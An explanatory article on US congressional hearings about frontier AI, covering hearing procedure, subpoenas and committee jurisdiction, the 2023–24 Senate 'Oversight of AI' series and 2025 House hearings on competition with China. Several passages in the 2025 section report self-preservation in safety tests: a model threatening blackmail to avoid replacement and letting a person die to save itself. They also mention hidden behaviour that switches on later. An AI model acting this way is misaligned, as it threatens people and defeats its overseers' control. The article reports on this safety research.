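# Congressional hearings on frontier AI models, AI agents and AI coding tools: the questions, the testimony and the effect on policy

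## How a congressional hearing works

A congressional hearing is a formal meeting at which a committee of the US House of Representatives or Senate hears testimony from witnesses and questions them. Since 2023, committees in both chambers have held hearings on artificial intelligence, with testimony from AI company executives, academic researchers, security specialists and critics of the industry. A hearing has no legal force of its own, so a committee cannot use one to fine a company or order a model off the market. Hearings can affect policy only through later steps.

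The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, sorts hearings into four kinds in *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026). Legislative hearings gather information on a bill, or on a subject that might lead to one. Oversight hearings review how federal agencies carry out policy. Investigative hearings look into alleged wrongdoing by officials or private parties. Confirmation hearings, which only the Senate holds, examine a president's nominees. Any hearing held away from Capitol Hill is also called a field hearing. The kinds overlap, and one member may ask an AI company's witness for expert advice while the next questions the witness about suspected wrongdoing.

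### The technical terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was one in September 2025, but newer models have since surpassed it.

An AI agent, also called "agentic AI", is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions on computers with little or no human approval of each step. An agent told to move an office's files to a new server would list the files, write and run the transfer commands, check which ones failed and retry those. An AI coding tool is software in which an AI model writes, changes or reviews program code. The simplest tools suggest the next line while a programmer types. The most capable, which take a bug report and return a finished repair, are also agents.

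An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and alter. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released models this way, so a hospital in Ohio could run one on its own machines. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. For example, a developer might put a million questions to a rival's model and train its own on the answers. Distillation is called "adversarial" when a developer does it at scale and against the rival's terms of use.

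### Choosing the subject and the witnesses

The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, picks the hearing's subject and date. A committee can hold a hearing before any bill exists. In the House, the chair must announce the date, place and subject at least a week ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). The chair can shorten the notice for good cause if the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, agrees.

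The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the official record of a fairly ordinary AI hearing, shows the stages described below. The committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation held the hearing on September 17, 2025, with Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, in the chair. It was not about a particular bill, and its subject, the future of artificial intelligence, was very broad.

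The majority controls the witness list but normally negotiates some places with the minority. A House rule protects the minority if those talks fail. Minority members may call their own witnesses on at least one day if most of them ask the chair before the hearing ends. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes this as a backstop that members rarely use. Some committees set aside a third of the places for the minority, as House Rules Committee Democrats (2011) noted.

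Mace's hearing had that proportion. The record marks one of its three witnesses, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, as the minority's. The other two, by implication the majority's choices, were Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Political scientists treat the choice of witnesses as partly partisan, and Fabrizio and Turner Lee differed on state AI laws much as the parties that invited them might have expected. Fabrizio asked Congress for a 10-year pause on enforcing those laws, and Turner Lee opposed one. The inviting party was a poorer guide to the witnesses' views on the dangers of frontier models. Hammond expected AI systems to build their own successors within the decade and named loss of control as his biggest concern, while Turner Lee was sceptical about existential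 threats.

### Invitations and subpoenas

According to an older Congressional Research Service guide, the chair usually sends each witness a formal letter of invitation with the purpose, date and place of the hearing, and perhaps a limit on the opening statement. Witnesses can decline the invitation, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has declined one.

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Most House chairs can issue one on their own authority, often after notifying or consulting the ranking member. Most Senate chairs need either the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. A House chair who wants an AI company's internal test results can therefore usually demand them without any colleague's agreement. *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, notes that comprehensive figures on the use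 of subpoenas are not readily available because neither chamber requires committees to give public notice of them.

A company that objects to a congressional subpoena must generally refuse to comply, wait for Congress to act and then raise its objections, because courts conduct "virtually no pre-enforcement review" in most circumstances, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *The Power to Investigate*. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes two main ways for Congress to act. The full House or Senate can certify a contempt citation to the executive branch for criminal prosecution, or Congress can ask a court for a civil judgment that the recipient must comply. Prosecutors in the executive branch decide what to do with a contempt citation, so the threat of prosecution is weaker when a committee is at odds with the administration.

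### Testimony and questions

Witnesses file written testimony in advance, usually longer than what they will say aloud. House committees are supposed to post it at least 24 hours before the witness appears, and must post it within a day afterwards. Witnesses from outside government attach a résumé and disclose federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing's subject. They must also state whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organization with an interest in that subject. Unless a committee's own rules go further, they do not have to disclose corporate donations, so a scholar whose think tank takes money from an AI developer can testify about that developer without mentioning the money.

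Not every committee swears in its witnesses, and the oath is most common at investigative hearings. The Oversight Committee has a rule for it, and Mace had all three witnesses stand and raise their right hands, although nobody was accused of wrongdoing. She then gave each of them five minutes to speak. A light in front of the witness turns green at the start, yellow after four minutes and red at five.

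Attendance can be low. The House needs only two members present to take testimony, and the Senate needs only one. Six of the subcommittee's ten members attended this hearing.

Each member also gets five minutes for questions and answers. Chairs commonly alternate between the parties in order of seniority, though some recognize latecomers in order of arrival. House committees can give chosen members up to an hour, split equally between the parties, or let staff question witnesses.

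The five-minute limit strongly influences what members ask. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, asked for yes-or-no answers on whether the stakes of AI development are high and whether the country needs the best possible workforce. All three witnesses agreed, which told the subcommittee very little, and when Turner Lee tried to return to an earlier question, he told her he was short of time. Yes-or-no questions can still be informative. When Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked whether AI will create more jobs than it displaces, Fabrizio said yes, Hammond predicted that everyone would become a software engineer, and Turner Lee said the nature of jobs would change. Mace then obtained unanimous consent for a second round, in which she questioned Hammond and he described how smugglers move advanced chips to China through intermediaries in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan. She would hardly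 have had time for those questions in her first five minutes.

### What goes into the record

Members can add documents to the record during a hearing. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, submitted an article on AlphaEvolve, Google's AI coding agent for designing algorithms, and Mace accepted it by saying "So ordered." Nobody debated the article's accuracy. A document's presence in a hearing record shows little more than that a member wanted it there.

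After the hearing, members can send witnesses written questions, called questions for the record. Mace allowed five legislative days for them. A legislative day runs from the House's convening to its adjournment, so five of them can take well over a calendar week. Members can use written questions to follow up on what a witness could not answer at the hearing. Burlison had asked Fabrizio which rules she would like to see in a federal framework, and she offered to get back to him. The record lists only one set of written questions, from the ranking member, Shontel Brown of Ohio, to Turner Lee, the witness Brown's own side had called. Fabrizio may have replied to Burlison privately. The published volume does not include Brown's questions, but it states that such documents "may be available upon request."

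Official transcripts appear between two months and two years after a hearing, according to *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025), a dataset built from 16,130 hearings from the 108th Congress, which began in 2003, through the 117th. Committees usually print transcripts but don't have to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* (2006). Written testimony and webcasts come out much sooner. The testimony that Senate committees post often leaves out the questions and answers, according to the U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions about Committees*, so the webcast is often the only complete account of a recent hearing.

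### Meetings that are not hearings

A markup is the committee meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. It doesn't require witness testimony, and its votes directly affect the bill, unlike the questions at a hearing.

Briefings are informal sessions in which a company or agency informs members or their staff. Much of an investigation happens this way, in private, and participation is voluntary unless the committee issues a subpoena. In a transcribed interview, which is more formal, committee investigators question a witness in private while a court reporter transcribes everything. *Oversight Risks Behind Closed Doors*, by the law firm Wiley, describes these interviews as nominally voluntary, with an implicit understanding that a subpoena may follow a refusal. Witnesses are usually not under oath, but investigators routinely remind them that federal law requires truthful statements.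 A deposition is similar but taken under oath, and a committee with the authority can compel one.

### Which committees claim AI

House Rule X and Senate Rule XXV define committees' jurisdictions broadly, so several committees can claim AI at once. The table lists the main committees, the part of AI each covers, and the conditions on each committee's subpoenas under the rules that the Congressional Research Service compared.

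| Committee | Its usual way into AI | Who can authorize a subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Consumer protection, privacy, communications | Chair, after notice to the ranking member |
| House Judiciary | Liability, copyright, competition, criminal law | Chair, after consulting the ranking member |
| House Homeland Security | Cyberattacks; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Chair, after notice to the ranking member |
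| House Oversight and Government Reform | Government use of AI, and any other matter | Chair alone |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | Research, technical standards | Chair, after notice to the ranking member |
| House Select Committee on China | Chip exports, Chinese models, distillation | Chair alone |
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Consumer protection, science, communications | Chair, unless the ranking member objects within 72 hours; committee vote |
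| Senate Judiciary | Liability, copyright, competition, criminal law | Chair with the ranking member's agreement; committee vote |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Cyberattacks, government use of AI | Chair, normally after 72 hours' notice |

Members ask about what their committee can act on, so its jurisdiction shapes their questions. A cybersecurity panel asks who is attacking which networks and whether the government heard in time, while a judiciary panel, which handles the courts and civil claims, asks who pays for the damage. Jurisdiction also limits a committee's power to compel testimony, which covers only matters that its chamber has assigned to it. In *United States v. Rumely*, the Supreme Court upheld the reversal of a contempt conviction against a seller of political books because the committee's authority covered lobbying of Congress and he had tried only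 to influence the public.

A committee's jurisdiction, however, only loosely determines what its members discuss. Mace's subcommittee has cybersecurity in its name, but members discussed hacking only in a short exchange and spent most of the afternoon on jobs, electricity and Chinese access to chips. House rules let the Oversight Committee investigate any matter at any time, even one that belongs to another committee, and its members use that freedom.

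### From a hearing to a law

After a member introduces a bill, the chamber's presiding officer refers it to a committee, or sometimes to several. In the Senate, it usually goes to the committee that covers the bill's main subject. A hearing may come before or after the referral, or not at all. According to the Congressional Research Service, a committee does not have to base a bill on testimony, or mark one up because it held a hearing. At Mace's hearing, Hammond recommended the GAIN AI Act, a Senate bill to give US companies first refusal on chips bound for China. Mace asked whether the House had a version, and Hammond said he did not believe so. Exchanges like this can lead to bills.

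Most bills fail at the next step because the chair never schedules a markup. If the chair does schedule one, House members normally get three days' notice, and the public gets the text at least 24 hours ahead. Most House committees can work on amendments with a third of their members present, but a majority must be physically present to send the bill to the full House. The bill then needs floor time, which the majority party's leaders control. In the Senate, a minority can block most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate.

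Both chambers must then pass identical text. If their versions differ, a joint conference committee may negotiate a single one, the chambers may trade amendments, or the bill may stall. The president can veto the bill, and Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. All of this must happen within one two-year Congress. The 119th ends on January 3, 2027, and any AI bill unfinished by then lapses, even if it has had hearings, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

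## The Senate's first hearings on AI oversight, 2023 to 2024

Between May 2023 and September 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, had brought the subject to public attention. Blumenthal said at the first session that Congress had acted too late on social media and must not repeat the mistake with AI, and many of his colleagues made the same comparison.

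| Date | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Rules for AI | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) |
| July 2023 | Principles for regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (Mila, an AI institute in Quebec), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) |
| September 2023 | Legislating on AI | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
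| January 2024 | Journalism | Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance), Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) |
| April 2024 | Election deepfakes | David Scanlan (New Hampshire's secretary of state), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media) |
| September 2024 | Insiders' perspectives | Helen Toner and William Saunders (both formerly of OpenAI), Margaret Mitchell (formerly of Google), David Evan Harris (University of California, Berkeley) |

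### Licences and a new agency

Thirteen senators attended the May session, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government license and test models "above a threshold of capabilities". He gave more detail when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses which rules they would make. Under Altman's plan, a new agency would license the most capable models and could revoke the licenses. Each model would have to pass safety tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would check the results.

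Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, proposed that a company planning to release a system to 100 million people should first have to persuade outside reviewers that the benefits outweighed the harms, much as drug makers must persuade the Food and Drug Administration. An agency would watch the system after release and could recall it. Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and to rely on existing regulators.

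IBM's Montgomery gave two senators different answers about a new agency for AI, so neither exchange alone represents the company's position. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence and asked whether AI needed an agency too. Altman and Marcus said yes. Montgomery said "I don't think so," and Graham told her he couldn't understand that answer. Later Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether she could imagine needing a specialized agency, and she said "Oh, absolutely." When he asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right agency, she spoke of giving Congress the skills and resources to regulate uses of the technology, and ended with "So, yes."

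Deciding what a licence should cover was harder. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough for the whole technology, and noted that a rule on labelling AI-made images would not need one. Altman agreed, and said he wanted licences for much more powerful systems in the future, not for the models of 2023. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, then asked him for a definition that could go into a law. Altman said the easiest one was the amount of computing power used to train a model, though Congress would have to adjust the figure as algorithms improved. He preferred a list of capabilities, which would be more accurate but harder to write. His examples were the ability to change a person's beliefs or behaviour and to help create new biological agents.

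Blumenthal had spent most of his career in law enforcement and doubted that a new agency would achieve much by itself. He told the witnesses that the companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and scientific staff. But by July he had concluded that some kind of agency was necessary.

### Testing models and reporting accidents

The July session fills a second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified that the company and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons. They found that existing tools could supply some of the specialist knowledge required, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from that, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. He gave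 no figures in his opening statement, so listeners could not check the trend for themselves.

Amodei asked Congress to require safety tests before release, some of them run by third parties and government security experts. He was open to either a new agency or an existing one taking charge, as long as oversight began quickly. He also warned that the science of testing was at an early stage, and that regulation without good measurement would be "a rubber stamp". As an example, Blumenthal said that Anthropic had used leading biosecurity specialists for its tests, while another company had apparently used graduate students, and that no law set a standard for either. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise, but he thought fixed requirements would soon go out of date because developers kept discovering that tests they had trusted were unreliable.

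Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, wanted licences for people as well as organizations. He also wanted governments to stop companies from releasing more large open-weight models, because anyone could cheaply retrain one to run a disinformation campaign. He estimated that good regulation could make a "rogue AI" about 100 times less likely. He did not show the senators how he reached that number, which is probably best read as a statement of confidence.

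Russell, a computer scientist, supported an agency and proposed two further measures. Developers would have to build in a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. If a system broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons, the government would take it off the market until its developer could show that the violation would never happen again. He argued that no government could match the industry's spending, but that a company that might go out of business would have a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding its systems.

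Blumenthal then said that aviation has a public system for reporting accidents, but an AI company that discovered an alarming failure had no duty to tell anyone. All three witnesses supported a reporting requirement, and Amodei saw no conflict between the requirement and innovation.

### Lawsuits and Section 230

Hawley preferred courts to regulators. In May he said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that supervise them, and he proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the company responsible. Altman thought people could already sue. Marcus objected that a case can take a decade and that existing law barely covers, for instance, a foreign government producing billions of false statements. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself. Montgomery wanted to hold companies to a standard of reasonable care, which would make them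 liable when they were careless.

Several senators also asked about Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming its protection. Within weeks Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, and in July Blumenthal said they had based it on testimony to the subcommittee. Judging by the May transcript, the witnesses played a smaller part than that. Hawley suggested the statute, Marcus called it an important start, and Blumenthal said he had advocated abolishing Section 230 about 15 years earlier. The senators already wanted the change, and the testimony let them say that the industry had not objected. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

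### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

The two senators announced their "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act" on September 8, 2023. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The framework text, published by Blumenthal's office, makes five recommendations in fewer than 500 words. The table compares its main provisions with what senators and witnesses had said in May and July.

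| Provision | Who had proposed or backed it | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| An independent body licenses developers of models such as GPT-4 and of models for high-risk uses | Altman, Marcus, Bengio, Russell | Altman wanted licences only for more powerful future models |
| Developers test models before release, and the oversight body can audit them | Altman, Marcus, Amodei | Altman also wanted audits by outside experts |
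| Developers report serious accidents, and the public can look them up | Blumenthal, with the July witnesses' agreement | Amodei described sharing dangers with other companies more than with the public |
| Victims can sue, and Section 230 does not protect AI | Hawley | Marcus thought lawsuits too slow to be the main remedy |
| Export controls keep advanced models and hardware from adversaries | Amodei | Amodei also wanted companies to secure models stored on their own servers |
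| Developers disclose information about training data and give researchers access | Blumenthal, Marcus, Montgomery (on disclosure) | Little |
| People have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI | Montgomery, Altman, Russell | Little |

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework leaves out recalls and the public money for safety research that all three July witnesses had wanted. It also does not restrict the release of open-weight models inside the United States. It calls for "safety brakes", a term Blumenthal had used in July for Russell's kill switch, but in the published text the term covers notice that an AI is making a decision and the right to human review of that decision. A company could provide both without being able to shut a system down.

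The witnesses most plausibly influenced the provisions for a licence and an agency, because Blumenthal's opening statement in May, which he gave before any witness had spoken, mentioned neither. It already included testing, disclosure, access for researchers, limits on some uses and liability. The witnesses were not the only source of the licence and agency proposals. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, told the May session that he had proposed a digital commission the year before. The executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had also raised the licensing of AI software with the House Science Committee in June 2023.

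The subcommittee discussed the framework on September 12, a day before senators met company leaders at the first of Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). Blumenthal told the hearing that regulation was certain and that only its timing and content were undecided. In *Oversight of AI*, the law firm Crowell said it expected a right to sue to bring "a spate" of lawsuits. A year later, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the framework as proposed. The 118th Congress ended without creating a licence or an agency, although the two senators returned to testing in 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

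### What former insiders said

At the last session, in September 2024, the subcommittee heard from people who had worked inside the companies. Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that for long periods OpenAI had security weaknesses that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He said he had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions about more capable systems. Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said that people inside the leading companies took the prospect of human-level AI much more seriously than outsiders realized.

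Saunders's account is consistent with what Altman had told the subcommittee 16 months earlier. Altman had described more than six months of safety testing before OpenAI released GPT-4, and a company can test a model thoroughly but still leave it easy to steal. Saunders's account also points to a gap in the framework, which would have made licences conditional on testing, risk management, data governance and accident reports. The framework did not expressly require developers to protect their models from theft, and it gave no protection to employees who reported problems.

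### A study of the whole series

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (March 2026), Leach examined all six hearings, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, to find which understandings of AI the participants shared. Leach first listed the witnesses by employer and by the interest they represented, such as the technology industry, universities or the media, then sorted passages of testimony, most about three lines long, into themes.

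Leach found that participants assumed that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were advancing the country's values and interests by building it. The first assumption is the best documented. Altman told the senators in May that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but added that current systems could not do such things. In July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without any such qualification. Leach argues that when senators accept these promises as facts, present harms start to seem worth tolerating.

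The witness list supports part of Leach's complaint about who was heard. No union, consumer group, civil rights organization, environmental group or federal regulator had a witness at any of the six hearings. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, spoke at length about songwriters whose work had trained AI models. Hawley described contractors in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT, some for as little as $1.46 an hour. No songwriter or contractor testified. A member of the Alphabet Workers Union and several advocacy groups got letters into the May record, but senators could not question the people who wrote them.

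Leach also says that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but this depends on who counts as industry. The study's text gives ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, which doesn't match its list of 21. The list labels eight witnesses simply as technology industry, three more, including Marcus and Bengio, as industry combined with academia or research, and two as formerly industry. The industry share is therefore between 38% and 62%, and the higher figure includes some of the industry's sharpest critics.

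Leach coded the testimony alone, so the results cannot be compared with a second reader's judgement. The study quotes examples of each assumption but does not count them, so readers cannot check how often "frequently" was. Leach was also looking for industry-friendly ideas about progress from the outset, and some of the quotations mean something different in context. The study introduces the case for a hands-off approach with a remark by Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, about an "American way of putting things in place", but she was asking for guardrails so that the United States would not simply defer to other countries' rules. Senators who believed that AI was inevitable still wanted to regulate it. Booker said that the genie was out of the bottle while asking Marcus how to set up an agency.

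### Rules that favour the largest companies

Leach portrays an industry seeking permissive rules. That fits Montgomery's testimony better than that of Altman, who asked for a licence that the government could revoke. Critics argued that the leading companies requested such rules because they could afford them and their smaller rivals could not. At the May session, Marcus warned that regulation could amount to a show in which nothing really changed except that the burden kept "the little players" out. Blumenthal likewise warned that rules can help big companies get bigger.

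Altman had told Welch, just before Marcus spoke, that regulators should put the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and leave room for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects. Marcus said he fully agreed. Altman's thresholds were meant to leave that room, but they would protect a small company only while it stayed well behind. A start-up that caught up with OpenAI would need the same licence and would have far fewer lawyers. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework had no exemption for small companies at all, and it would have covered any developer of facial recognition. But the established companies did not all support licensing, as Montgomery's reluctant answers to Graham show. Altman also told Booker that very few companies could train frontier models anyway, because of the resources required. If so, a licence would have added little to the obstacles that newcomers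 already faced.

In May 2023 Altman told Kennedy that he would form "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. By May 2025 he had changed his position, telling the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous". He was already worried about competition in 2023, when he warned that an agency might slow American companies and let China move ahead. But he also said then that licences were meant for the more powerful models still to come. By 2025 OpenAI was selling much more capable models than GPT-4, so by his 2023 reasoning the case for a licence had grown stronger.

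The reversal also complicates the critics' charge, because a company counting on licences to hold back its rivals would have had reason to keep asking for them. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI risked very little by supporting a licence in 2023, when Congress had no bill to create one.

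## The hearings of 2025: competition with China and AI-run cyberattacks

By 2025 many members of Congress shared Altman's worry about China. Republicans controlled both chambers, and House committees discussed AI largely as a contest between the United States and China. In June the House Select Committee on China had many bills to promote, but the loss of control over AI that some of its members feared had so far appeared only in experiments and forecasts. In December two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee discussed a hacking campaign that had already happened, and their members were much less sure how to respond.

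### A race with China

The House Select Committee on China announced the hearing a week in advance in *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), which called AI an arms race. The hearing took place on June 25, 2025 and lasted an hour and 40 minutes, according to the committee's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chaired it, and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was the ranking member. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy.

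Moolenaar said in his opening statement that the country was in "a new Cold War". Of the 14 members who asked questions, 11 described AI as a race or competition with China. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about dangerous Chinese AI without calling it a race. Two Democrats, André Carson of Indiana and Ro Khanna of California, did not mention China in their questions. In 2026, however, Carson told the same committee that the hearing had made it "very clear" that the stakes of the competition with China could not be higher, according to a transcript from his office.

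Members of both parties believed the United States was in a race with China, but they favored different policies for winning it. They asked mostly about what the country needed to win, above all chips and electricity. Moolenaar promoted his Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to verify their location. Beall supported it, citing an estimate by two think tanks that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China the year before. Clark said the AI industry would need 50 gigawatts of power by 2027. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that China had built more than 400 gigawatts of new capacity in 2024 and the United States little more than 50, and he criticized the Republican budget bill for ending most tax credits for clean energy. Krishnamoorthi cited the race in arguing against deporting foreign-born researchers.

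Krishnamoorthi also showed the committee a test in which his staff had asked Claude, Anthropic's model, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for a blog post promoting eating disorders. Claude refused and DeepSeek's model wrote one. He then turned to the No Adversarial AI Act, which he and Moolenaar were introducing that day to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. A single request is weak evidence for comparing two models, and the test had little to do with the bill's main purpose of keeping government data out of China. Clark, whose company competes with DeepSeek, said the bill sounded sensible, though Anthropic would want to read the details.

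Beall questioned the premise more than anyone else. He said the United States was in two races, the familiar contest for economic and military advantage and a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He described the second as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whoever built it. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure that risk, and for narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. Torres, by contrast, expected the first country to reach superintelligence to become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else, which assumes that the country could control what it had built.

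### Questions about losing control

Five other members asked about AI systems escaping human control, or about the research and international rules that might affect that risk.

| Member | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat, Illinois) | Did an AI in an Anthropic experiment let a person die to save itself? | Clark: yes, in an extreme test scenario |
| Neal Dunn (Republican, Florida) | Should he worry about a model that tried blackmail in a test? | Clark: no, because companies do this research and publish it |
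| Seth Moulton (Democrat, Massachusetts) | How could countries agree on limits to the most dangerous uses? | Mahnken: the United States should lead its allies. Beall: it must first decide what it wants on strategic stability, autonomous weapons and superintelligence |
| Jill Tokuda (Democrat, Hawaii) | Could a country lose control of its AI and create an independent actor that the whole world must deal with? | None at the hearing; she ran out of time and asked for written replies |
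| Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) | How can the United States use AI to automate AI research while keeping China from doing so, and where is the red line? | Clark: study Chinese progress and solve the safety problems. Beall: automated research is the red line |

Clark had described the blackmail test in his opening statement. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4, its most advanced model at the time, to work as an assistant at a fictional company. It gave Claude emails implying that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some versions of the test, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in such tests, but that Anthropic had not seen this behavior in the real world.

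Clark's reassurance to Dunn was weak, because publishing a fault warns people about it but does not repair it. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better". Dunn had also asked whether Chinese AI could behave normally for months and then change. Clark said that developers can build in such hidden behaviour, and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test a single model for it.

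Moran observed that programmers no longer write each rule an AI system follows, and that AI systems would soon conduct their own research. Clark answered that nobody would want a system to design its successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. Moran had asked for a line that China must not cross. Beall said the danger starts when a system can build its own successors, and that the government had to be able to test for that ability. His answer applied equally to an American company. Moran agreed with Beall and then repeated that the United States had to win the race.

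Khanna asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require third-party checks, even if the checker only confirmed that a company was following its own standards. Clark said it was "too early", because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. In July 2023, his colleague Amodei had asked the Senate for compulsory tests, so Anthropic was now asking for less. Clark also expected extremely powerful AI by the end of 2026 or early 2027. If everyone had agreed on the tests by June 2026, Congress would have had little more than six months to make them compulsory before then.

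In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Clark should simply have told Khanna yes, because Congress can start building a testing regime before it knows the exact tests. He accused Clark of repeatedly holding back on how serious the risks were, but thought the members' questions were a real improvement. He also quoted the commentator Peter Wildeford, who called the session the most serious discussion of human-level AI in the history of Congress. That is generous, because Bengio and Russell had discussed rogue AI and kill switches with senators two years earlier.

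### Whether safety rules would help China

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, thought safety and speed were in conflict, and asked how much getting safety right would slow the United States down in the race with China. Clark said there had been no trade-off so far. He compared AI to cars, which people buy partly because they have airbags and seat belts. Mahnken said that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down, and suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risks.

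Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member who had testified to the Senate in 2024, had disputed that picture of China seven weeks earlier. She appeared on May 7, 2025 before the House Judiciary subcommittee that covers intellectual property and AI, at a hearing recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025). She told Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, that people who oppose regulation because of China tend to overlook the "pretty hefty" rules China imposes on its own AI industry. She thought a fixed checklist of development steps would harm American companies, but that disclosure rules would not, because they leave a company free to build its systems as it likes. She also argued that regulation could help the industry by making consumers trust its products. Her evidence was that consumers trust products less when the label mentions AI, but this is little help in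 predicting how rules would affect the speed of frontier research.

Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired the subcommittee, objected more specifically that forcing companies to disclose trade secrets would give foreign adversaries an advantage. John Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the example of a 2023 executive order, since revoked, that would have required some developers to tell the government how they protected their models' parameters. He said that hackers would eventually get into any database of this information and use it as a list of targets.

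Toner answered that the government had two interests, protecting the companies' secrets and understanding what they were building, and that it could pursue both. In her written testimony, published by CSET, she supported the second interest by citing forecasts from the heads of leading AI companies, who expected AI as capable as human experts within two to five years. She added that such systems would transform the international order even if they arrived later than forecast.

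Her argument depended on how little the secrets most worth protecting overlap with the information she wanted companies to disclose. The secrets were the models themselves, the methods and data used to make them, and hardware designs. The disclosures would cover the results of safety tests, the goals companies train models to pursue, how they manage risks and how they use AI internally. Where the two overlap, she said, companies could share information with the government through secure channels, or let independent auditors inspect it at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. She also wanted legal protection for employees who report problems.

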